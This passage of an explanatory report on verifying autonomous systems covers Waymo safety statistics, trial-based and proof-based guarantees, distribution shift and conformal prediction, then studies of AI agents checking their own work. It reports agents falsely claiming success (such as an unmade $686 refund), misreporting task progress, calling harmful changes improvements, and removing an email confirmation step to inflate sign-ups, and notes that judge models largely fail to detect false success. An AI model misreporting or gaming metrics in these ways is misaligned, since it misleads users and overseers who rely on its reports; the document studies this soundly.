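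Passing that mark does not prove that the cars cause fewer deaths. The RAND figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and federal data from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo car. According to *Data*, an Arizona news report, a motorcyclist ran into the back of the car and fell, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist and fled. Few people would blame the Waymo car, but the company counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death counted, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo also assesses each software release separately, so its total pools the records of successive policies. At the current pace, a single release would need more than 16 months to cover 275 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to give separate figures for fatal crashes.

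The evidence is much stronger for less rare harm. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Based on its percentages, that is about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The count may rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown when it can't get the police report in time. The 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is about 0.03 per million miles, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. Crashes with any injury were 82 per cent less frequent than for human drivers.

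Those are the company's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, has made an independent comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which left 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. Results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

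Both comparisons have limits that more miles of the same kind would not remove. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the cars in the IIHS study did not use freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes. They also often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways too, and its cities get little or no snow. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking. In the same article, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that aggregate figures can make unusual cases seem less important.

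Almost all of this evidence came after the cars were carrying passengers. Waymo treats its crash statistics as a check on earlier decisions. It bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument that combines its methods, measurements and test results.

### What earlier confidence is worth

The zero-failure rule is based only on a system's trial record. A safety researcher objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for system-safety specialists. The researcher argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how far driving increases the confidence people already have.

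A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose proofs and simulations have made the engineers 90 per cent sure that the robot never collides, and they assign the other 10 per cent to a collision rate of one in 10,000. After n clean crossings, the probability of the bad rate is

0.1x / (0.9 + 0.1x), where x ≈ e^(−n/10,000).

Here x is the chance that a robot with the bad rate would have made this many crossings without a collision. About 7,500 clean crossings bring the probability that the robot has the bad rate down to 5 per cent. Engineers who started out undecided, at 50 per cent, would need about 29,400, close to the figure from the zero-failure rule.

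The engineers need 22,000 fewer crossings only because they started out 90 per cent confident. If the simulator left out forklifts that reverse, that confidence was too high, and 7,500 crossings are too few. Prior confidence therefore justifies fewer trials only as far as other evidence supports it.

### Why a proof needs fewer trials

The warehouse proof needed no crossings, but it assumed, among other things, that the robot never takes more than two steps to cross and that no forklift moves more than one cell per step. *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, says that developers find it hard to state and verify the assumptions about the environment that make a model usable. It also asks for evidence on every defined operating scenario.

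The zero-failure rule also applies to those assumptions. If the engineers time 3,000 crossings and none takes three steps, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 does, but they have not shown that it never happens.

Even so, the proof greatly reduces the number of trials needed, because it identifies more frequent events that must coincide before a collision can occur, and these take fewer trials to measure. As long as the other assumptions hold, a three-step crossing leads to a collision only if a forklift starts at distance 3 and keeps approaching at full speed. Suppose a forklift did this in 15 of the 3,000 crossings, which puts the true frequency below one in 100. If such approaches are independent of three-step crossings, the collision rate is below one in 100,000. The engineers could obtain that result in 30 days, whereas direct trials would take 300,000 clean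 crossings, or more than eight years.

The combined confidence is only about 90 per cent, because either estimate may be wrong. A bigger worry is that the two events may not be independent. A dropped parcel delaying the robot and a forklift approaching may both be more likely at busy times, in which case multiplying the two rates underestimates how often they happen together. The engineers also need evidence for the remaining assumptions, such as working sensors, except where a device such as a speed limiter enforces them.

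So the complaint about data is justified for trials that must rule out rare failures. It is much weaker for proofs, although someone still has to check the environment model, and the rarest violations of its assumptions are the hardest to find.

### When the forklifts get faster

Now the warehouse buys forklifts that move two cells per step. The robot still enters when a forklift is at distance 3, but the new forklifts can reach it before it finishes crossing. The proof is still correct for the slower forklifts it assumed, but it doesn't cover the new ones.

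If one crossing in 50 starts with a new forklift at distance 3 or 4 and approaching at full speed, the robot will have about two collisions a day, while an engineer who looked only at the old certificate would expect none.

A trial record becomes just as outdated. The 30,000 clean crossings involved slow forklifts, and the zero-failure rule assumed that p stayed the same during and after the trial. According to the mailing-list post, Koopman is right that such assumptions are normally wrong, but the calculation is still useful for testing overoptimistic claims. A record too short to support a claim under ideal conditions can't support it under real ones either.

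Some changes are small enough for old evidence to remain useful. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, study bounds of the form

new risk ≤ old risk + ρL.

Risk here is the expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. ρ is the average distance the inputs have moved, and L is the most the expected loss can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose the robot predicts its crossing time from the weight of its load, with a risk of 0.02. If loads become 5 kilograms heavier and the risk can rise by at most 0.01 per kilogram, the new risk is at most 0.07.

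The published theorem is too strong, however. Gokavarapu and colleagues calculate L from the loss function and the predictor alone, and their proof leaves out how outcomes vary with the input. A predictor that always answers "two steps" has an L of zero by their method, so the theorem implies that heavier loads can't increase its error, but they can if they slow the robot down. The bound holds if L also covers how quickly the real crossing times change with weight, but engineers need data on the robot to establish that rate.

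The bound also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Gokavarapu and colleagues note that without this assumption, the error includes a term that nobody can identify from new inputs without their outcomes. The faster forklifts break this assumption, because a parked forklift at distance 3 gives the same reading whether it can move one cell per step or two. The readings may not change at all, leaving ρ at zero even though entering has become dangerous.

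### Thresholds that rely on the past

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee using little data and no model of how errors arise. For example, a robot might predict how far the nearest forklift will move during a crossing. Engineers take its errors in 99 past crossings, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the 95th as a safety margin. The robot enters only if the gap is larger than the predicted movement plus the margin.

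Suppose the next crossing is exchangeable with the others, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the margin. Once faster forklifts arrive, new crossings are not exchangeable with the earlier ones, and the 95 per cent guarantee no longer applies even though the margin is unchanged.

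Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin as results come in. The method keeps a working error allowance a and computes the margin from it, so that a smaller allowance gives a wider margin. After each case it makes the update

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + η(α − eₜ),

where α is the target error rate, η is a small step size, and eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Adding up T updates and rearranging them gives

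average miss rate = α + (a₁ − a at the end) / (ηT).

The allowance can't drift far below 0 or above 1, because at 0 the margin covers every possible movement and there are no more misses. So the last term shrinks as T grows, and the average miss rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing.

That guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to the next crossing. With a target of 5 per cent, an allowance of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, the robot could underestimate the forklift six times in a row before the allowance fell below zero and it stopped entering. The long-run average would still meet the target. Such a run of errors is acceptable when predicting delivery times, but in an aisle it could cause six collisions.

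### The power-grid study

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) demonstrates both problems with real calculations for power grids. Grid operators must ensure that no single line failure overloads another line. A full calculation for every possible outage takes too long to repeat after every decision, so operators use a quick approximation to score each outage's danger and skip the full calculation when the score is low.

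Manoharan used past data to set a threshold so that at most 15 per cent of the skipped outages would overload a line. The study then increased the load on three public grid models. The share stayed within that limit on the model with 300 buses, or junctions, but reached 50 to 86 per cent on the other two, which have 118 and 1,354 buses. Under heavy load, outages with the same score were much more likely to cause an overload.

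Adaptive conformal inference helped, but on the largest model the share stayed at roughly 50 per cent or more. Of the outages that caused an overload under stress, 97 per cent had a score that predicted no overload, and no threshold can separate dangerous outages from harmless ones with the same score. This result is weaker evidence against adaptive methods in general than it looks, because their long-run guarantee assumes that they can fall back on trusting nothing, which here would mean running a full calculation for every outage. Manoharan's version seems always to have skipped some.

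The study's own method takes a fresh random sample of the current outages, runs the full calculation on them and sets the threshold from the results. If the sample contains no overloads, 90 per cent confidence requires at least 15 outages for a limit of 15 per cent, and 45 for a limit of 5 per cent. This is the zero-failure rule again, with 2.3 in place of 3 because the confidence level is lower. The methods compared as follows on the largest model.

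| Way of choosing which outages to skip | Skipped outages that would overload a line | Outages fully calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Quick approximation alone | 33.5% | 1% |
| Quick approximation with a 10% buffer | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold from past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Calculate only the highest scores | 6.8% | 47% |
| Threshold from a fresh sample | 1.1% | 47% |

The fourth method also stayed within the limit, but an operator could not have known in advance that 47 per cent was enough.

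These large failures came from artificial stress. In a more realistic test on the 300-bus model, Manoharan replaced the usual way of sharing out generation with a controller that minimised cost and ignored possible outages. The old threshold then let through 16.6 per cent, only slightly over the limit. Using the fresh sample kept the figure to 4.3 per cent, but 84 per cent of the outages then needed full calculations. All the tests were simulations, and none involved a trained controller.

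The fresh-sample method works well for grids because an engineer can calculate the effect of an outage without cutting the line. A robot can find out whether a real crossing ends in a collision only by crossing. It would also need far more data, because its limit is one failure in 10,000 rather than 15 in 100. Even at 90 per cent confidence, it would need about 23,000 fresh crossings each time conditions change.

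### A service that its developer paused

Developers can respond to doubtful conditions in the field by pausing a service. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to fix how its cars operated around freeway construction sites, *Data* reports. Federal records listed no incident involving a Waymo car and freeway construction in Phoenix.

The company's published safety record could not have shown whether the cars handled these sites well, because its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Having no incidents is also weak evidence unless the cars had passed very many sites. After 100 sites without an incident, the rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Construction changes the layout of a road, so evidence from one month may not apply to the next.

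Waymo in effect narrowed its operational design domain, as supporters of pre-deployment verification recommend when an assumption becomes doubtful. This avoids the need to gather new evidence on passengers but makes the service less useful. It also depends on somebody noticing the doubtful condition, which a count of crashes would not have revealed in Phoenix.

### What self-verification still needs

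A robot that checks itself collects data under the conditions in which it works, without a separate trial. For frequent, measurable quantities, this makes it easier to gather enough evidence and keep it current. For example, a robot that tracks its crossing times can detect a worn motor within a few crossings, while an old certificate would still be based on a crossing time of two steps.

Rare changes take longer to detect. By the zero-failure rule, if the robot encounters a new forklift in one crossing out of 50, it needs about 150 crossings to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one. If it encounters one in 1,000 crossings, it needs about 3,000, or 30 days. Until it meets one, its experience is the same as if nothing had changed. The first encounter may be a collision, so the robot can't rely on outcomes alone to learn that its rule has become unsafe.

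How the robot uses its old data matters just as much. Suppose it checks that drivers have to brake hard in no more than 5 per cent of its crossings. Over 10,000 crossings the rate was 1 per cent, and then new forklifts raise it to 20 per cent. A check that pools all the data compares

(100 + 0.2m) / (10,000 + m)

with 5 per cent, where m is the number of crossings since the change. The pooled figure passes 5 per cent only after about 2,670 crossings. The robot would therefore report success for almost 27 days while the true rate was four times the limit.

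In a check based on the latest 100 crossings, the measured rate of hard braking would typically exceed the limit after about 21 new crossings. But 100 crossings are too few to establish that a rate is very low. Even if none involved hard braking, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. A self-checking system therefore has to rely on either old evidence that may no longer apply or recent evidence that may be too scarce. Engineers who test before deployment face the same choice when they decide whether last year's trials are still valid.

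The robot's own confidence doesn't solve this problem, because a confidence estimate learned from past crossings relies on the same relation between readings and outcomes that has just changed. If the readings look familiar, the robot may be highly confident and wrong. Something similar happened in the grid study, where a third of the outages that the approximation marked as safe were dangerous under stress, and requiring a 10 per cent buffer made no difference. The comparison is only suggestive, because that approximation was a physical formula, not a learned confidence estimate. A robot does better when it measures outcomes, as it does with crossing times, because they can reveal a change that doesn't show in the inputs.

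A learning robot also changes the conditions it operates in. If it learns that a shortcut saves time, it will start to encounter forklifts and corners that are rare in its records. Manoharan points out that a new controller can likewise push a grid into unfamiliar states. The robot's old evidence becomes less relevant even though the warehouse hasn't changed, and a policy that changes every night leaves little time to collect new evidence.

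The robot can gather evidence faster by checking the proof's assumptions than by counting its own collisions. Every forklift in view provides a speed reading, whether or not the robot crosses. With 1,000 readings a day, three days without a two-cell move would put the share of such moves below one in 1,000. But those readings cover only the forklifts in the warehouse at the time, so they can't rule out a faster one delivered since.

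## Can a system's own verdict be trusted?

A robot that times its own crossings can check its predictions against a clock, but a language model that reviews its own reasoning may have only that same reasoning to check it with. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models did not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, cite this result against methods in which a model criticises and revises its own output. Newer agents can get outside evidence about their work by running programs, reading files and querying databases, and several groups have measured how well they use it.

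### Agents that test their own solutions

A terminal agent is a language model that operates a computer by typing commands and reading the output. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten of these agents on the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1. Each agent attempted every task three times.

For each run, three language models read the record and found the first point where the agent had a complete solution, right or wrong. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official test. They could then compare the test's result with the result of the agent's own checks.

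In one task, an agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Its first attempt was wrong. The agent ran Coq, used the error message to correct the faulty step, and ran Coq again. This time the proof passed. Self-checking worked much less well across all the tasks.

| Question | Average | Range across the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent check its complete solution? | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
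| If the solution was wrong, did the checks expose an error? | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| If the checks exposed an error, was the solution wrong? | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| If the solution was right, did it pass? | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| If the solution passed, was it right? | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| If the checks exposed a real error, did the agent repair it? | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

The agents tested their finished solutions even though the software that ran them did not instruct them to, but their tests were too weak to find many of the errors.

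The labels behind these figures describe the output of the agent's commands, not how the agent interpreted it. A check counted as exposing an error even if the agent overlooked it, so 61.4 per cent may overstate how many errors the agents noticed. But the labels cover only the first round of checks, and an agent could still find an error later. A very narrow check, such as listing a directory to confirm that a file exists, also counted as a pass. A pass therefore means only that the first checks found nothing wrong, not that the agent considered the task and judged it complete.

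Three language models also did the labelling. On 20 runs with labels that people had corrected, they were right 77 to 87 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues reduced the effect of individual mistakes by using the majority label, where there was one.

### What a pass is worth

Passes were right only half the time partly because most solutions were wrong to begin with. On average, only 32 per cent of the agents' first complete solutions were correct. If a share c of solutions is correct, Bayes' rule gives the share of passes that are correct as

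0.9025c / (0.9025c + 0.3857(1 − c)).

The first term counts correct solutions that pass, and the second counts wrong ones that pass. The checks expose 61.43 per cent of errors and miss the other 38.57 per cent. If 300 of 1,000 solutions are correct, about 271 correct ones and 270 wrong ones pass, so about 50 per cent of the solutions that pass are correct. The same two rates also determine how far an error signal can be trusted.

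| Solutions correct to begin with | Correct, given a pass | Wrong, given an error signal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 90% | 95% | 41% |

In each row, a pass multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by the same factor, 0.9025/0.3857, or about 2.3, so the final probability depends heavily on how often the agent was right before the check. The last column falls because a better agent makes fewer errors to find, while its checks still wrongly flag about a tenth of its correct work. An agent that starts out 90 per cent correct and rewrites its solution after every error signal would change correct work more often than wrong work.

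Results from the ten agents cast doubt on the table's assumption that checks stay equally good as agents improve. GPT-5.5's first solutions were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Yet GPT-5.5's checks exposed only 50 per cent of its wrong solutions, compared with 70 per cent for the smaller model. One plausible explanation is that stronger agents make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to find. Of the solutions that GPT-5.5 passed, 64 per cent were right, whereas the average rates would predict 69 per cent.

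Repeating checks helps only if each one adds new evidence. An agent that is 50 per cent sure its solution is correct would need to pass six independent checks of average strength to be 99 per cent sure. Its checks are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that has misread the task may repeat that mistake in every test it writes.

### Reports of progress

Many agent frameworks use the model's own reports to decide whether a task continues or stops. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested such reports on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with simulated customers. They told each agent to end every message with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished. They worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated system before looking at the agent's answer. Before an agent had changed anything, they accepted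 either of the first two tags, because the system's state is the same in both stages.

Eleven models completed the full set of telecom tasks. Four of them usually left the tag out, and most of the others were reliable at some stages but not at others.

| Correct reports, telecom tasks | Before acting | Partly done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
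| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The older models performed worst in the middle of a task. Among the five models whose weakest stage was the middle, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong tags at that stage named an earlier stage. For example, an agent might change a customer's settings and still report that it was about to act. The other wrong tags marked the task as finished.

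Some of the newest models make the opposite mistake and report too little progress. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra tagged the stage correctly 74 to 100 per cent of the time when a task was partly done, but only 48 to 64 per cent of the time once it was finished. All their wrong tags on finished tasks named an earlier stage. Some of these errors may be disagreements about what "finished" means, since certain tasks end with a transfer to a human adviser and customers do not always confirm that the problem is solved. Reporting too little progress is usually less harmful than claiming completion too early, although an agent that wrongly treats a refund as unpaid might issue it twice.

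The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra depend on lenient scoring. Both models wrapped the tag in JSON, a common data format, and the researchers removed the wrapper before scoring. Under strict scoring, GPT-6 Astra got 0 per cent at every stage. Software that reads such tags literally would have received no usable reports from that model, even though it was always right mid-task.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote the conversations so they could ask for a report at any stage. In most failures, the models either gave no report or acted instead of reporting. Telling the models the correct stage did little to close the gap between unfinished and finished tasks, which suggests not knowing the stage was only a small part of the problem.

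Changing the agent's circumstances had a much larger effect. When the researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent across nine models, even though the task was no further along. A model might reasonably treat its own part as finished, but a framework that acted on the report would close an unfinished task. The researchers made both changes together, so this comparison cannot show which one mattered more.

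How a framework uses reports also affected results. In a separate simulation with eight models, a version that relied on progress tags completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than one that stopped when the model made no further tool calls. Missing tags ended 22.7 per cent of the runs with tags, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6 per cent. The two versions also had different instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

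### False success

An airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a booking and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted cases like this in 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight families of models. The benchmark checked the final state of the simulated system to determine whether each run had failed. Advani then used word patterns to classify the agent's last message in each failed run as a false claim of success, an admission of failure, or ambiguous.

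| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

These percentages are shares of failures, not of all claims of success. False successes made up about 10 per cent of all airline and retail runs. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, 11 or 12 per cent of all such claims would have been false. That rate is much lower than for the terminal agents' passes, largely because the agents in the airline and retail runs completed about 78 per cent of their tasks.

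False successes ranged from 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. In its false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The word patterns used to classify failures are fairly reliable, since they agreed with Advani's own reading of 200 failed runs in 91.5 per cent of cases. But a fifth of all failures were ambiguous.

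The 3 per cent figure in telecom may be low because the simulated customer in that domain can also check the state of the system and contradict a false claim. Advani treats this as an observation, not as proof that the customer made the difference, because it comes from a single domain with only 15 false successes. Another possible explanation is that Advani's word patterns count messages about a transfer to a human as honest failures, and Wang and colleagues note that 20 telecom tasks require such a transfer. A fairer test would give customers in the airline and retail tasks the same ability to check and see whether false success became less common.

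To rule out message wording as the cause of the result, Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for shopping, payments and email. Some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded success in 75.8 per cent. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, and Advani excluded runs with no record and two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. False success is therefore not confined to polite closing messages, but the figure is a poor guide to how often current agents falsely report success.

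A second language model that read the conversation did little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. Advani measured this with AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5. None of the five judge models scored above 0.65 on τ²-bench with any of the prompt types tested, even when given the full task specification. The judges gave too much weight to confident language, which false successes contain.

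A simple statistical classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, it caught 72 per cent of false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge, though half of its flags were false alarms. It would make a useful filter for human reviewers, but it can't replace checking the database. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed about 20 to 25 per cent of the classifier's verdicts and a similar share of the judges'.

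### When an agent grades its own improvements

Some agents work in a loop without supervision and decide after each change whether they have made progress. Park and Choi tested this by having an agent change a website to attract more sign-ups for a service. A simulator, which the agent could not reach, calculated the number of sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of steps. A separate rule decided whether to keep each change.

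The researchers compared three rules, running each three times for six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed that its change was an improvement in all 54, but sign-ups did not rise in 30 of them (56 per cent).

| Basis for keeping a change | Kept changes that did not help | Average sign-ups at the peak | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 10 of 18 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
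| Verdict of a separate, stronger model | 4 of 9 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0 of 8, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All the runs started with about 33 sign-ups. In one of them, the agent removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, which raised sign-ups to 104 in three cycles. It then added customer praise and another email field, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent had described all six changes as improvements.

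The separate model could read every file and change, but not the simulator's results. It kept four changes that did not help and rejected three of the eight that did. It could not determine how negatively the simulated visitors responded to a longer page.

Park and Choi then gave the agent a task in which success was visible in the work itself. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. On this task, the separate model kept no useless changes and so matched the direct measurement. When the loop relied on the agent's own report, half the changes it kept were still useless.

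That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the rule based on the agent's own report kept a change whenever the agent had edited files and explained why. The rule didn't require the agent to compare the page with the list of requirements. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation is poor evidence of success. It doesn't show that an agent would have failed if it had counted the words on the page.

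This was a small pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model and a simulator whose preferences they had set themselves. They also changed the definition of a false improvement after registering their plan. The original definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and under it all three rules had a perfect record on the first task. The new definition also counts harmful changes, which is more sensible, but the late change makes the result exploratory.

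Even a direct measurement can reward the wrong thing. The agent once removed the email confirmation step for new users. Measured sign-ups rose, but the separate model rejected the change because it would inflate the total with unverified users. A real business might well reject it too.

### Robots that detect their own failures

A robot can falsely appear to have succeeded without claiming that it has, for instance by closing its gripper on nothing and carrying on. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, a monitor that looks for inconsistent plans and stalled progress as signs of such failures.

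Many recent robot policies generate a short sequence of actions, carry out part of it and then generate another, so successive plans overlap in time. If one plan moves the arm left around a box and the next moves it right, the robot may be about to fail, or there may be two good ways around the box. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that plans from such policies can vary greatly from one step to the next. Sentinel therefore compares the whole range of actions the policy might produce at each step, not just the one plan it uses.

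A robot can also follow a bad plan consistently. To catch this, Sentinel uses a second model that answers questions about whether the task is progressing, based on video of the robot. Sentinel needs only a description of the task and recordings of successful runs, so engineers don't have to collect failures first. SMARLA, the collision monitor trained on an agent's value estimates, needed hundreds of failures for training.

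Other monitors read signals inside the policy's neural network. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), one such monitor caught 99 per cent of 77 failures it had not seen and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of 88 successful runs. Results on a physical robot were much weaker, with AUROC scores of 0.70 and 0.60. *ActProbe* (2026) suggests that one reason internal signals may transfer poorly between tasks is that they mix the robot's behaviour with the appearance of the scene. Its monitor uses only the robot's actions, so it also works with policies whose internal signals are inaccessible.

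The successful monitor typically raised its alarm 10 steps after the failure began, which may be too late to help. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates an alarm together with the response to it. The researchers restore the robot to its state at a given moment, try different interventions and measure how much more effort it then takes to complete the task. An alarm is of little use if no available response improves the outcome. The terminal agents had a similar problem, since they repaired only about half of the errors their checks exposed.

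### Does self-checking still help?

Supporters of self-verification can reply that an imperfect check is often much better than none. In the terminal study, average accuracy rose from 31.9 per cent at the first complete solution to 57.3 per cent at the end of the run, and every agent gained at least 14.6 percentage points. These agents did not meet Sutton's standard of maintaining only what they could verify, but they corrected a large share of their own mistakes.

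However, checking may not account for the whole gain. The gain reflects all the work agents did after their first complete solution, and some of them might have improved a rough draft without testing it. Luo and colleagues did not run the same agents with checking switched off, so it is unknown how much the checks contributed.

Training can make self-checking more useful. Luo and colleagues let a smaller model produce a solution, then had a stronger model continue the same session, checking the solution and repairing any errors it found. They kept only the sessions that passed the official test and trained the smaller model to imitate the stronger model's part. The smaller model therefore learned from corrections to the kinds of mistakes it makes.

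The method raised the final accuracy of three Qwen3.5 models by 9.7, 16.9 and 11.6 points, while training them on the stronger model's complete sessions raised it by only 1.1, 8.6 and 7.1 points. On a different benchmark of software repairs, training on complete sessions reduced accuracy by 6 to 26 points, while the new method's effect ranged from −2.2 to +4.3 points. Better checking accounts for only part of the new method's gains on the first benchmark. On average, 5.5 points came from better first solutions and 7.2 from work after them.

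An earlier experiment, *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), trained the judgment more directly. Small models solved mathematics problems and then scored their own answers. A program checked both against the correct answers and rewarded correct solutions and accurate scores. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored its own work correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 26.8 per cent for a version trained only to solve problems.

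That improvement is somewhat misleading. Random guessing between "right" and "wrong" would be correct about half the time, so the low starting figure probably includes many scores in the wrong form. The model with 7 billion parameters solved 42.9 per cent of its problems, so calling every answer wrong would have been correct about 57 per cent of the time. All three trained models beat that, at more than 69 per cent. The practical benefit was smaller, as the two larger models beat a simple majority vote by only 0.2 and 1.9 points with four attempts per problem.

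Both training methods relied on an outside test to decide which solutions were right, so this kind of training is easiest where people already have a reliable way to check the work. Results on mathematics problems and terminal tasks can't show whether the resulting skill carries over to tasks without such a check.

### When a self-check works

A self-check works best when it compares a clear requirement with evidence that doesn't depend on the system's own account of its work, such as an error message from Coq or the number of words on a page. A confident closing message doesn't qualify. The system also needs time to act on the result and some ability to fix the error.

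Suppose the warehouse robot delivers 95 per cent of its parcels and confirms each delivery by checking that its gripper is empty. A dropped parcel also leaves the gripper empty. If this check passes 90 per cent of successful deliveries and half of the failed ones, a parcel that passes has about a 97 per cent chance of having arrived. If the robot instead reads a scale on the shelf that wrongly passes only 2 per cent of failures, the chance rises to 99.9 per cent. The robot is verifying itself in both cases. It can go back for a parcel that the scale does not register, but it could not undo a collision.

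## What each approach can guarantee

With a good shelf scale, delivery reports are very reliable, but the robot still reports a few failed deliveries as successful. The warehouse proof rules out every collision, but only in a model of the warehouse.

| Form of the guarantee | Usual source | What must be true for it to hold |
|---|---|---|
| "In every behaviour of this model, no collision occurs" | A proof, a model checker or a shield | The model includes everything the surroundings can do, the sensors work as modelled, the deployed component is the one the engineers analysed, and the proof software has no relevant bug |
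| "With probability at least 1 − δ, the failure rate is below this limit under these conditions" | Trials, including held-out safety tests | The trials are independent and resemble later use, nobody chose the policy with the same data, and the policy stays the same |
| "No violation so far" | A monitor's record | The record captures every relevant event, and the monitor checks often enough |
| "The system judges that it succeeded" | A self-check or a closing message | The judgment depends on the actual state of the world, and error rates measured elsewhere also apply to this case |

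The probability 1 − δ limits how often a bad policy passes the test. The share of passing policies that are bad also depends on how many candidates were bad to begin with, as with the terminal agents' checks. If engineers test 100 policies with δ at 5 per cent, and 90 of them break the limit, then on average up to 4.5 bad policies pass, along with at most 10 good ones. Almost a third of the policies that pass could therefore be bad.

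Proving something about every behaviour of an agent is much harder when the agent composes its plans at runtime. Foster defines a safety envelope as a set of permitted states, which the agent satisfies if no policy it might generate can take it outside that set. He warns that a direct proof may be intractable or succeed only vacuously, as it would for an agent that could do almost nothing. He instead recommends a small trusted mechanism, such as a sandbox or a budget limit, which has far fewer behaviours to examine.

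### What a finite record can settle

A monitor has only the record of the run so far, so it needs three verdicts. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run would meet the requirement, "violated" if none would, and "undecided" otherwise.

| Requirement | Can the verdict become "satisfied"? | Can it become "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never hits a forklift | No | Yes, at the first collision |
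| This parcel eventually reaches its shelf | Yes, on delivery | No |
| This parcel reaches its shelf within 200 steps | Yes, on delivery by step 200 | Yes, if step 200 passes without a delivery |
| The robot keeps returning to its charger forever | No | No |

A monitor can refute a safety property but not an open-ended progress property. For example, it cannot determine whether a robot will keep returning to its charger, however long it runs, because the robot may stop returning after a thousand visits or resume after a long absence.

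A deadline solves this problem by changing the requirement. A parcel that arrives at step 201 meets the original requirement but breaks the 200-step rule, so someone has to decide how many steps to allow. If the deadline is too short, the monitor will report failures for slow but successful deliveries, and if it is too long, the verdict may come too late for anyone to act on it.

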